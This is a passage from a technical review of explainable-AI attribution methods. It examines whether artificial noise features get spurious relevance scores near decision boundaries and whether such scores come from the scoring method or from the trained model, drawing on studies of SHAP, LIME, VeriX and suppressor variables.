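|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 and 2 | 7% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0) | 0.2 and 0.2 | 43% |
| (1, −0.8) | (0, 0) | 2 and −1.6 | 8% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (−1, −1) | 2.2 and 2.2 | 6% |

The last three rows describe patterns equally close to the class boundary, with log-odds of 0.4 from their real features. The artificial feature has a large share only when each real contribution is small. In the third row, the real contributions are large but mostly cancel. The shares use absolute values, so this cancellation does not increase the artificial feature's share. In the fourth row, the reference point lies in the other cloud, so the real contributions must be large to bring the log-odds close to the boundary.

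Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from the reference point to the pattern. In this model, each feature's share is the same whether the method uses the log-odds or the probability, because the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path but multiplies every feature's contribution equally at each point.

### Scores based on the predicted class

A stricter kind of explanation depends only on whether the predicted class changes. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) searches for a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction even if every other feature moves by up to ε, and it calls those other features irrelevant. All features are irrelevant if no allowed change can alter the class, and all belong to the explanation if changing any single feature can alter it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls such a set a minimal sufficient explanation, meaning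 that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

A method that moves one feature at a time would flag the artificial feature only within a narrow band around the class boundary. VeriX moves several features together, so it can flag the artificial feature much farther from the boundary. In the two-cloud classifier with w = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, moving x₁ can lower the log-odds by 1, moving x₂ by another 1, and moving *a* by 0.15. If a pattern has log-odds of 2.1, the artificial feature is far too weak to change its class alone.

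VeriX goes through the features one by one, adding each to the irrelevant set if the predicted class cannot change when all the features in the set vary together. If it starts with x₁ and x₂, their combined effect is 2, which is not enough to change the class, so both join the set. Adding *a* would bring the total to 2.15, which is enough, so the explanation consists of the artificial feature alone. This is formally correct, because holding *a* fixed guarantees the prediction, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a list of the most important features.

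If the search starts with *a* instead, it declares *a* and x₁ irrelevant and keeps x₂, so the result depends on the order of the search. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with the features least able to reduce the network's confidence, because this produces smaller explanations. In the additive model, this order also keeps the artificial feature out of the explanation unless the log-odds are below 0.15. They found that the size of an explanation helps to detect incorrect predictions, as one might expect if uncertain patterns have more features that could change the class.

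The computation can also make an irrelevant feature look relevant. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) separates features that change the class from "unknowns", and includes both groups in the explanation. An artificial feature among the unknowns would be like an undefined piece in SIVIA's search, because its presence in the explanation would not prove that it could change the prediction.

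### Where the additive model fails

The additive model assumes that the artificial feature can move the log-odds by the same amount for every pattern, but in real networks this amount varies. The feature's reach for a given pattern is the range of log-odds the network produces as *a* runs from −1 to 1 with everything else fixed. The output can cross the surface only if the threshold lies within that range. This requirement applies to any classifier with a continuous output, but a pattern far from the surface could still meet it if the feature's reach for that pattern is unusually large.

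The reach can vary in the network that Adam and Likas used for their control. Each of its two hidden units applies the tanh function to a weighted sum of the features, and tanh flattens out for large positive or negative sums. Its slope is 1 when the sum is 0 but only about 0.01 when the sum is 3. If the real features push both units into the flat parts, the artificial features hardly affect the log-odds. They have much more influence for flowers that leave a unit in its steep part. Those flowers may often be the ones near a boundary between species, since the network separates species by switching its hidden units, but the steep part need not coincide with an output of 0.8. With two units, the log-odds can also rise and then fall as *a* increases, which splits the active values into separate pieces and makes the formula for R invalid.

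In a decision tree, changing the artificial feature can have no effect on the output for most patterns. A split on that feature affects only the patterns that reach it, so the change may not affect a pattern with a predicted probability near the threshold, even when it can affect one classified more confidently.

Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed slope. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) shows two-dimensional examples in which these regions were packed much more densely near the decision boundary than away from it. The weight on an artificial feature could therefore change several times within a short distance of the boundary, whereas the additive model holds only if the weight is constant there. *On the Local Complexity of Linear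 Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports earlier findings that the number of regions around the training patterns drops sharply late in training. Novak and colleagues likewise found that networks trained on handwritten digits were less sensitive near training images than between them, so artificial features could have more influence on new patterns that differ from the training data.

The gradient at a pattern may also describe the wrong boundary. Wang and colleagues show that if the nearest piece of boundary lies outside the pattern's own region, the gradient can point towards the extension of another piece, which may not be a real boundary at that location. They prove that if the gradient changes smoothly enough around the pattern, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the nearest boundary, so gradients describe the boundary more accurately close to it. Far from the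 boundary, an artificial feature with a high gradient might not affect where the nearest boundary lies.

Methods that fit a simple model around a pattern have a related problem. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for slightly altered versions of the pattern. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) found that the nearest point on the decision boundary had the most influence on LIME's scores, and suggests that the scores should be more stable when the second-nearest point is clearly further away. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) illustrates how, near a jagged boundary, two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels can have the same prediction but different top-ranked features. A method could give an artificial feature a high score for one such patient and a low score for the other, even if both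 are equally close to the boundary.

Moving away from the surface doesn't always make scores cleaner. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tracked the logit of the correct class as an image changed gradually from a uniform baseline to the original picture. In the additive model, the logit would rise at a constant rate. In three image networks, it made 90% of its rise in the first 28% to 49% of the path, on average, and then levelled off.

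The gradients for individual pixels did not vanish where the output levelled off. The pixels' contributions from this flat part mostly cancelled out in the total, but their overall size was 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the contributions from the steep part. They were also noisier and pointed in a substantially different direction. When Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, the ranking from the steep part predicted the effect on the output much better than the ranking from the flat part. With integrated gradients, an uninformative pixel could therefore receive much of its score from the stretch where the network's output was hardly changing, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the near-surface explanation.

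## Has the near-surface explanation been tested?

If closeness to a decision surface causes spurious relevance, artificial features should score above zero for patterns near a surface but not for patterns farther away. Testing this requires artificial features, scores for individual patterns, and a measure of each pattern's distance from the surface. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) appears to come closest to such a test. It uses artificial features and scores individual patterns, but it sorts the patterns by the model's uncertainty instead of by distance.

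### Noise features and uncertain predictions

Explaining a single prediction can take thousands of runs of the model, so Mikriukov and colleagues wanted a way to tell in advance, with little computation, which explanations would be reliable. They used epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. They measured it as the variance of several predictions for the same pattern. These predictions came from the 100 trees in a random forest or, for logistic regression, from 20 models trained on resampled versions of the data.

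The experiment with artificial features is in an appendix:

1. Add columns of Gaussian noise to each dataset. The forests got between one and ten noise columns for every real feature, and logistic regression got between one and three.
2. Retrain the models on the enlarged tables.
3. Pick 50 test patterns with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 at random.
4. Compute the SHAP values of every feature for each of these patterns, and from them the signal mass.

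Signal mass is the share of a pattern's total attribution that goes to its real features:

signal mass = Σ |φᵢ| over the real features / Σ |φᵢ| over all features,

where φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i. The remainder goes to the noise. If a method spread its attribution evenly over all the columns, signal mass would be 50% with one noise column per real feature and 9% with ten.

Low-uncertainty patterns consistently had a higher signal mass than high-uncertainty patterns, and the random group fell in between. Mikriukov and colleagues call the shift towards noise in the uncertain group substantial. They show the sizes only in a bar chart and don't mention repeating the training with other random seeds.

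We would expect this result if the near-surface explanation were right. But it supports that explanation only if uncertain patterns lie near a decision surface and if a larger share for the noise means that the noise had a larger effect.

### Are uncertain patterns close to a surface?

Mikriukov and colleagues describe uncertain patterns as lying near poorly defined decision boundaries, but they did not measure the distance. For a random forest, much of the connection between uncertainty and closeness to the boundary follows from the definition of variance, because high variance across the trees rules out a confident prediction. If the trees' probabilities for a class average p, their variance cannot exceed p(1 − p). A pattern with p = 0.98 therefore has a variance of at most 0.02, and a pattern with a variance of 0.2 must have p between 0.28 and 0.72.

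Whether patterns near the surface also have high epistemic uncertainty depends on how pure the trees' leaves are. If the trees grow until every leaf contains only one class, each tree's probability is 0 or 1, and the variance across trees is exactly p(1 − p). Sorting patterns by uncertainty is then the same as sorting them by how close p is to 0.5. Mikriukov and colleagues let their trees grow to 15 levels, which is probably deep enough for most leaves to be nearly pure. With larger, mixed leaves, the trees could all give a probability of 0.5, and a pattern on the surface would then have no epistemic uncertainty.

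Logistic regression gives a similar result by a different route. For small differences between the resampled models, the variance of the predicted probability is roughly

[p(1 − p)]² × variance of the log-odds.

The first factor is about 160 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.98. The log-odds vary more for patterns with unusual feature values, but rarely enough to offset that difference. Most of the uncertain patterns should therefore lie near the class boundary here too.

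However, a predicted probability near 0.5 is not quite the same as a small margin, because the margin excludes the artificial features' contribution. If Mikriukov and colleagues calculated uncertainty with the retrained models, some patterns would have entered the uncertain group because the artificial features happened to counteract the real ones. This selection would raise the artificial features' share of the attribution in that group even if closeness to the decision surface itself had no effect.

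### A larger share need not mean a larger effect

In the additive model, an artificial feature's share of the attribution rises near a surface when the real contributions are small, even though its own effect stays the same. Signal mass has the same weakness because SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. That difference is usually larger for a confident prediction, so the real features get larger SHAP values. In logistic regression, this may explain most of the effect, since each noise column has the same weight for every pattern.

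In a forest, unlike in the additive model, the artificial features could also move the output more for uncertain patterns near a surface than for patterns elsewhere. A tree stops splitting a group once all its patterns belong to one class, which tends to happen early far from a surface. Where the classes mix, the tree keeps splitting, and with ten artificial features for every real one, many of those extra splits will use artificial features.

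Signal mass cannot separate these two causes, but the total attribution to noise in each group could. Mikriukov and colleagues had to calculate that total to get the signal mass. If it was the same in both groups, the forests responded equally to noise everywhere.

### Stability results from the same study

The study mainly concerns stability, meaning whether an explanation stays the same when the pattern changes slightly. Mikriukov and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their SHAP values, added a little random noise to the pattern, and ranked the features again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

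They did this for forests trained on three datasets, covering wines, dry beans and grains of rice. They divided the test patterns into thirds by uncertainty and drew 50 from each third. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10% of each feature's standard deviation, with ten repetitions. In every dataset and at every noise level, explanations were much less stable for the most uncertain third than for the other two.

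They also tested how much stability improves when uncertain predictions are left unexplained, using 500 patterns per dataset and noise of between 2% and 20%. They counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. The shares for all patterns below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Dataset | Stable, all patterns | Stable, less uncertain half | Mean τ, all patterns | Mean τ, less uncertain half |
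|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 0.821 | 0.937 |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 0.879 | 0.965 |

The improvement was smallest on the wine dataset, where uncertainty varied less between patterns. It disappeared there when a neural network and LIME replaced the forest and SHAP, with a mean τ of 0.747 for all patterns and 0.725 for the less uncertain half.

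On photographs of tomato leaves, they also found a rank correlation of −1.0 between average uncertainty and average stability across seven levels of added noise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding noise to an image tends both to make the network less certain and to change the explanation, so both averages move steadily with the noise level. The correlation would be perfect even if, at any one level, the uncertain images had explanations as stable as the others.

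Mikriukov and colleagues use the experiment with noise columns to argue that explanations of uncertain predictions are unstable because they rest partly on chance correlations. However, the stability tests used the original columns, so artificial features can't have caused the instability they found. A simpler possible cause is that when the real features all have small SHAP values, those values are close together, so a slight change in the pattern is enough to reorder them.

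The same problem affects their test of whether explanations pick out the right features. They replaced each pattern's top-ranked features with the median values from the training data and measured the change in log-odds. The change was much larger for patterns with low uncertainty, and they take this as evidence that the explanations of uncertain predictions miss the important features. But features often actually contribute less to the log-odds of a pattern near the decision surface, so replacing them could produce a smaller change even if the explanation were perfect.

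### Random features in other experiments

In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023) also scored artificial features pattern by pattern. They generated a dataset with three informative and three random features, trained a random forest, and counted how often each feature had a nonzero score.

One of the methods, CounterShapley, starts from a counterfactual explanation, which is a list of changes to a pattern that together flip its predicted class and are all needed to do so. It then divides the change in the model's output among the features on the list and gives every other feature a score of zero.

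| Method | Informative features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| CounterShapley | 83.8%, 35.5%, 31.3% | 5.0%, 6.9%, 3.2% |
| SHAP | 100% each | 100% each |
| LIME | 100% each | 100% each |

As in the Iris control, CounterShapley gave the random features zero for most patterns, with a few exceptions, while SHAP and LIME gave every random feature a nonzero score for every pattern. This fits the idea that only scores based on crossing a threshold single out a few patterns. Meulemeester and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to the forest's use of the random features. In a separate test on a small decision tree, SHAP and CounterShapley gave zero to two features the tree never used, but LIME did not. LIME's nonzero scores are therefore weaker evidence that the forest used the random features.

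Meulemeester and colleagues did not sort the affected patterns by distance from the surface, so their experiment does not show how close those patterns were. Some may have been far away. If changing two real features brings a distant pattern almost to the surface, a small change to a random feature can then flip its classification, which adds the random feature to the list.

Two of their other experiments show an effect of distance, but with real features. In one, the points fell into four quadrants with alternating classes. CounterShapley gave the horizontal feature a high score where the nearest surface lay horizontally and a low score where it lay vertically, while SHAP and LIME gave it nearly the same score throughout each quadrant. The other experiment used a logistic regression with five features, and the feature with the largest weight appeared in the most counterfactual explanations,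 so an artificial feature with a small weight should appear in few.

*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) examines how artificial features affect whole rankings, not individual patterns, in networks that combine several kinds of molecular measurement. The researchers added noise features, retrained the networks ten times at each noise level, and compared the SHAP rankings of the original molecules with those from networks trained without noise. Agreement fell steadily as the number of noise features grew. Networks of a fixed size kept nearly perfect test performance, while those whose layers changed size with the number of inputs got worse. Adding noise features can therefore change the scores of real features, but a ranking for the whole dataset cannot show whether patterns near a decision surface were responsible.

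### Evidence about boundaries without artificial features

Several other studies examine explanations near decision boundaries but add no artificial features. They are relevant only if whatever makes the scores of real features unreliable there also affects the scores of artificial features.

In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) built a function of two variables, x and y, in which one class forms a strip between two regions of the other. Only x affects the class. They ran LIME at two points near the edges of the strip and one well away from it, using two kernel widths, which control how large a neighbourhood LIME considers. Doubling the width changed x's score considerably at the two points near the edges, but not at the third.

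The variable y is close to an artificial feature because it has no effect on the class. But Dhurandhar and colleagues report instability in x. They also wrote the function by hand, so training could not have made it respond to y. The example shows that the size of a LIME score near a boundary depends on the settings, but it gives no reason to expect a nonzero score for a feature the function ignores.

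Their own method, LINEX, is designed to be more stable. It compares two resampled neighbourhoods of a pattern and gives a feature a score of zero if the direction of its effect differs between them. Near a class boundary, this can hide features that affect the prediction. In six pictures of clothing that seemed to lie near a boundary, blanking out the 15% of pixels that LINEX ranked highest never changed the predicted class, whereas blanking out the pixels chosen by a rival method always did. A method might therefore give artificial features low scores near a surface only because it overlooks features the classifier is sensitive to.

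*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* measures how much an explanation varies when the same method runs repeatedly on the same pattern and classifier. For about 94% of patterns, LIME's scores varied less at the pattern itself than at the nearest point on the decision boundary. The researchers also tested a rule that predicts a stable explanation if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% further away than the nearest. On 1,000 patterns from each of two datasets, 89.2% of the explanations predicted to be stable were stable, and these predictions covered 95.1% of all the stable explanations. The rule depends on the shape of the boundary around a pattern, not the distance to it, so a pattern very close to a single flat boundary could still pass.

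The evidence in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* is partly circular. The paper introduces a measure of an explanation's uncertainty and tests it on a boundary that oscillates rapidly in the middle of the plot and is smooth at the sides. The measure was highest in the middle, but its formula assumes that explanations of nearby patterns have less in common when the boundary between them is more complicated, so it was bound to respond to the oscillations. Three other measures without this assumption gave fairly uniform values across the plot. They capture a different source of uncertainty, the error in calculating the scores, which evidently did not grow much near the complicated part of the boundary.

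Formal explanations, the sets of features that must stay fixed to guarantee the predicted class, can be compared more directly with the classifier's confidence. Wu and colleagues computed them for 500 correctly and 500 incorrectly classified handwritten digits, and compared the number of pixels in each explanation with the network's confidence. A simple classifier that used both numbers could tell correct from incorrect predictions 82% of the time for digits and 73% of the time for traffic signs.

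In a related comparison on the digits, the average explanation contained 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Training the network to resist small malicious changes reduced these averages to 128 and 311. Both the larger explanations for incorrect predictions and the reduction after training fit the near-surface explanation, because incorrect predictions tend to be less confident and this kind of training tends to move decision surfaces away from the patterns. However, the pixels are all real features, and some of the additional ones may be legitimately relevant because they carry class information that matters only for ambiguous digits.

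### What a direct test would involve

A direct test could start from the Iris control, because the network is small and the new results can be compared with the original. Each run would draw new values for the artificial features, choose new starting weights and retrain the network. With 150 flowers and two artificial features, 200 runs would give 60,000 scores for each species' output. Scores from the same run share one set of weights, so the analysis should treat the run as the statistical unit, not the flower. Some runs should also keep some flowers out of training, to test whether the effect is more common in flowers the network has not seen.

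For each flower, the experimenter would record the margin m, the artificial feature's reach w and the interval score R. If the additive model holds, only flowers inside the predicted band should be affected, and when R is plotted against m/w, the affected flowers from every run should lie on the same downward-sloping line. In a real network, the points will depart from this line to the extent that the feature's reach differs between flowers.

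Part of this prediction is true by definition, because an interval score above zero normally requires the output to cross the threshold. Finding that every affected flower had the threshold within its reach would therefore show only that the software works. The test has to establish whether the margin determines which flowers are affected, or whether they stand out because of an unusually large reach. One could check this by giving every flower the median reach from its run, working out which would then be affected, and comparing that list with the actual one. If the lists largely agree, closeness to the threshold explains most of the spurious relevance.

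The next step would be to change the distance to the surface by moving the threshold, which requires no retraining. Changing the target from [0.8, 1] to [0.5, 1] or [0.95, 1] leaves the flowers, the weights and the reach the same but puts different flowers near the surface. If closeness causes the spurious scores, they should move to those flowers. If the same few flowers keep their scores at all three thresholds, something else about them is responsible.

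The experimenter should also change how strongly the output responds to the artificial feature while keeping each flower's distance from the surface the same. Setting the feature's weights to zero after training has the same effect on the output as setting the feature to 0, so no margin changes. The feature can no longer affect the output, so all its interval scores should fall to zero. Halving the weights instead should roughly halve the number of affected flowers without lowering the average score among those still affected.

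The same runs could answer the question that signal mass leaves open. One would plot each pattern's total SHAP value for the artificial features against its margin, both as an absolute amount and as a share of the total for all features. If only the share rises near the surface, the real features are contributing less there and the response to noise is the same everywhere. For forests, the trees should have a minimum leaf size, such as 20 patterns. Otherwise the variance between trees equals p(1 − p), and no analysis could separate the effect of uncertainty from that of closeness to the surface.

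The near-surface explanation would be weaker if many affected patterns had large margins, or if the same patterns were affected after the threshold moved. Such a failure would be most likely in a network with more hidden units, because its reach can vary more from one pattern to the next.

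## When an artificial feature scores above zero, is the method or the model at fault?

An artificial feature can score above zero because the classifier responds to it or because the scoring method makes an error. Telling these cases apart requires a rule for when the score must be zero and a way to test whether the classifier responds to the feature.

### What the dummy axiom forbids

The usual rule is the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a version of it for machine-learning models in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, restate it. Write f(x, a) for the model's output when one feature has the value *a* and the others have the values x. That feature must score zero if

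f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

The axiom requires a zero score only for a feature that doesn't affect the model's output. In the classifier with log-odds 1.9x₁ + 2.1x₂ + 0.3a, changing the artificial feature *a* changes the output, so the axiom doesn't restrict its score. A method complies whether it gives *a* a score of 0.3 or zero, and any error here occurred in training.

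The axiom's condition must also hold for every x, so if an artificial feature affects the output for one pattern in a thousand, the axiom no longer requires a zero for the other 999. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) shows how a local score can depend on what a model does far away, using simulated data with three groups of patients. In one dataset, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. In the other, group C followed X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ instead. Nothing had changed around a patient at the centre of group A, yet that patient's SHAP score for X₂ went from positive to negative. SHAP compares each prediction with an average over the whole dataset, so the model's behaviour in group C affects the scores in group A. Similarly, an artificial feature that a network uses in only one region could get a SHAP score for patterns in another.

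### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. It can be true to the model, meaning it describes how one trained model behaves, or true to the data, meaning it describes relationships in the world, which many different models could capture equally well.

They link the standards to a choice within SHAP. SHAP scores features with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. If a pattern's feature values are revealed one at a time, a feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Computing the expected output requires filling in the values not yet revealed. The interventional version of SHAP draws them from the data regardless of the revealed values, while the observational version draws values that fit the revealed ones.

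Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and a second feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a pattern where both equal 1, the scores are:

| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Observational | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the observational version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because x₁ is then probably high too. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing. x₂ therefore scores 0.4, the average of the two changes, even though the model never uses it.

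This breaks the dummy axiom as Sundararajan and Najmi define it. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists a weaker dummy property that holds for all Shapley values, including the observational ones. It requires a score of zero only if learning the feature never changes the expected output, and learning x₂ does change it.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, but the observational version gave it some importance because it correlates with the features the model used.

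The strongest example in favor of being true to the model is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan data and ranked each applicant's features by both versions of the score. They then set the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The experiment illustrates the standard of being true to the model more than it tests it, because this result was close to inevitable. In a linear model, the interventional score is the feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is the change the test measures.

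Their example of when to be true to the data is the search for genes that influence how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A model with an L1 penalty tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a score that describes only this model will miss genes that matter. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did. Adding an L2 penalty, which makes the model share weight among correlated genes, also helped the interventional ranking recover more of them. This approach took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

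An artificial feature that the model has learned to use is a problem for both versions, because they agree when features are independent and so both measure the model's response to it. The observational version accounts for how the features relate to one another, but not for how they relate to the class. A score that is true to the data about the features' relation to the class has to use labels from new patterns, as the loss of accuracy after shuffling does.

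Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They consider a white border added to randomly chosen images, and accept that a model's predictions could depend on it. They argue that methods that look for features contributing to performance should still not highlight the border, and that its share of the attribution should fall towards zero as performance improves. This fall is reasonable to expect as a tendency, but a model can perform well and still respond to noise.

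Researchers still disagree about which version of SHAP to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice a source of controversy, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats the observational version as standard. The dispute matters less for artificial features, which both versions should treat alike. In practice, however, the observational version has to estimate the correlations from data. With 200 patterns, a random column typically has a chance correlation of 0.07 with x₁. In the example above, that would give the column a score of about 0.035 even though the model ignores it, which would be an error of the method.

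### Finding the method's own error

The simplest way to expose such errors is to score a model that cannot respond to the artificial feature. Any classifier can be turned into such a model by replacing the feature's value with a constant, such as 0, before the classifier receives it. The condition of the dummy axiom then holds exactly, so any remaining score comes from the method. Comparing this score with the original gives a rough idea of how much the classifier's response contributed.

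*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* tests FeatureSHAP with noise and keeps only the cases where the noise leaves the output unchanged. FeatureSHAP removes different combinations of a prompt's parts, such as sentences or blocks of code, and measures how similar each new output is to the original. It then computes Shapley values that add up to 1.

In one experiment, the noise was a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar. In a harder one, it was part of another prompt from the same collection. The researchers tested four language models on writing and summarising code, and discarded every case where the noise changed the output by even one character. They compared the results with a baseline that assigned scores at random.

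| Noise | Task | Mean noise score | Mean under random scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical sentence | Writing code | 0.010 to 0.029 | 0.161 to 0.180 |
| Nonsensical sentence | Summarising code | 0.017 to 0.049 | 0.173 to 0.194 |
| Part of another prompt | Writing code | 0.009 to 0.025 | 0.146 to 0.170 |
| Part of another prompt | Summarising code | 0.017 to 0.035 | 0.163 to 0.190 |

The ranges cover the four models. The median noise score was 0 in every group, so at least half of the noise scores were 0, but the rest were sometimes fairly high. In the group with the highest mean, 0.049, the scores above zero must have averaged about 0.1 or more.

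These remaining scores may be correct, because the filter checks only the complete prompt. Shapley values also depend on prompts with parts missing, where the noise may affect the output. Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction and a noise sentence, and adding the noise to the instruction doesn't change the output. The noise alone, however, leads the model to write something with a similarity of 0.1 to the original output, compared with 0 for an empty prompt. The noise's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, 0 and 0.1, which is 0.05. The prompt passes the filter, and the score is exact and reflects a real response to the noise. Sampling error may also have contributed to the remaining scores, since the paper mentions exact calculation in one place and sampling in another.

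The filter also favours prompts where the model is hard to distract. For GPT-4.1-nano, only 54 of the 1,140 code-writing tasks passed the filter with part of another prompt inserted, although the researchers also excluded about 13% of the tasks for having too many parts.

A method can give noise a low score without measuring the model's behaviour. As a second baseline, the researchers asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to read each prompt and output and guess how important each part had been. Its mean scores for noise borrowed from another prompt were between 0.014 and 0.031, and FeatureSHAP had the lower mean in only five of eight comparisons. GPT-5-mini did not see the effects of removing any part, but the paper points out that it could recognise the noise as out of place.

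Gajewski and colleagues provide a clearer case of method error. They generated data from the formula Y = |X₁ + X₂| and added a third feature, X₃, unrelated to Y. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers and explained its output at a point near the kink at X₁ + X₂ = 0. LIME gave X₃ a substantial share of the attribution, while SHAP and their own method, VARSHAP, gave it almost none.

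On its own, this wouldn't show that LIME was wrong, because the network could have learned to use X₃. Gajewski and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They plotted the network's average output against X₃, which is a fairly weak check because opposite responses for different patterns would cancel out. More convincingly, they repeated the test on a model that computes |X₁ + X₂|, and LIME still gave importance to X₃, which that model cannot use.

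They blame LIME's assumption that the model is roughly linear around the point, but sampling error probably plays a part too. Exactly at the kink, the output rises equally in both directions, so the best straight line through it is flat and all three features have a true slope of zero. LIME fits its line to a random sample of neighbouring points, so each slope is slightly above or below zero by chance. If the neighbours are drawn from a bell curve and weighted equally, converting these tiny slopes into shares of the total would give X₃ roughly a quarter. Rerunning LIME with different random numbers would test this explanation, because a slope that arises by chance should often change sign between runs.

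Without a check of this kind, a benchmark can mistake the model's faults for the method's. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained networks on three simulated problems with 20 features, 14 or 15 of which were noise, and measured how much of the attribution went to the noise:

| Method | Linear problem | Sparse nonlinear problem | Interaction problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
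| SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |

Katakam counts all of this as error, and includes only patterns that the network classified correctly. Katakam notes that a high noise score for a misclassified pattern may correctly reflect what the network used. But that may also be true of correctly classified patterns, because the same network classifies both. The network had no regularisation and reached 100% accuracy on training data with partly random labels, so it must have memorised some of that randomness, and the noise features would have helped.

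The new method, AGOP-IxG, may therefore give low scores because it hides a real response by the network. It multiplies each pattern's gradient by a matrix built from the gradients of all the training patterns, which suppresses directions where the network responds only weakly or occasionally. This helps to find informative features, but not to find out whether a network has learned to use noise. Katakam knew the formulas behind the labels, so running the methods on those formulas instead of the networks would have isolated the methods' own errors.

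### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables are a harder case because a good classifier uses them even though they are unrelated to the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the simplest example. The class z is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the class plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the same noise alone, x₂ = η.

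| Class z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

x₂ alone does not predict the class, because its values are equally likely in both classes. The sign of x₁ gives the wrong class in the two middle rows. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the class every time, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

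In real data, the noise in two features is rarely identical. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weight for x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight for x₁. In one of the paper's settings, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the two weights almost equal in size. The formula for normally distributed noise gives an accuracy of about 87% with x₁ alone and 97% with both features. With other values, the suppressor x₂ can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature x₁, so ranking the features by the size of their weights doesn't solve the problem.

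Methods differ widely in how they score the suppressor. The next table uses the simple version, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and the pattern x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1.5. The last two rows are global scores.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Observational Shapley value | −0.27 | −0.73 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
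| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Both Shapley values give the suppressor a larger score than the informative feature. The observational version does so because x₁ = 0.5 alone points to the wrong class, and x₂ corrects this. Only the covariance gives the suppressor a score of zero, because the model's output equals z and the noise is independent of z. Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for the general version. LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also give the suppressor a nonzero score, but several methods based on how a feature varies with the output do not.

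An artificial feature would not reveal any of this. A permuted copy of x₂ cannot cancel the noise in x₁, so a good classifier gives it almost no weight. Boruta would confirm x₂ as relevant because x₂ scores well above its permuted copy.

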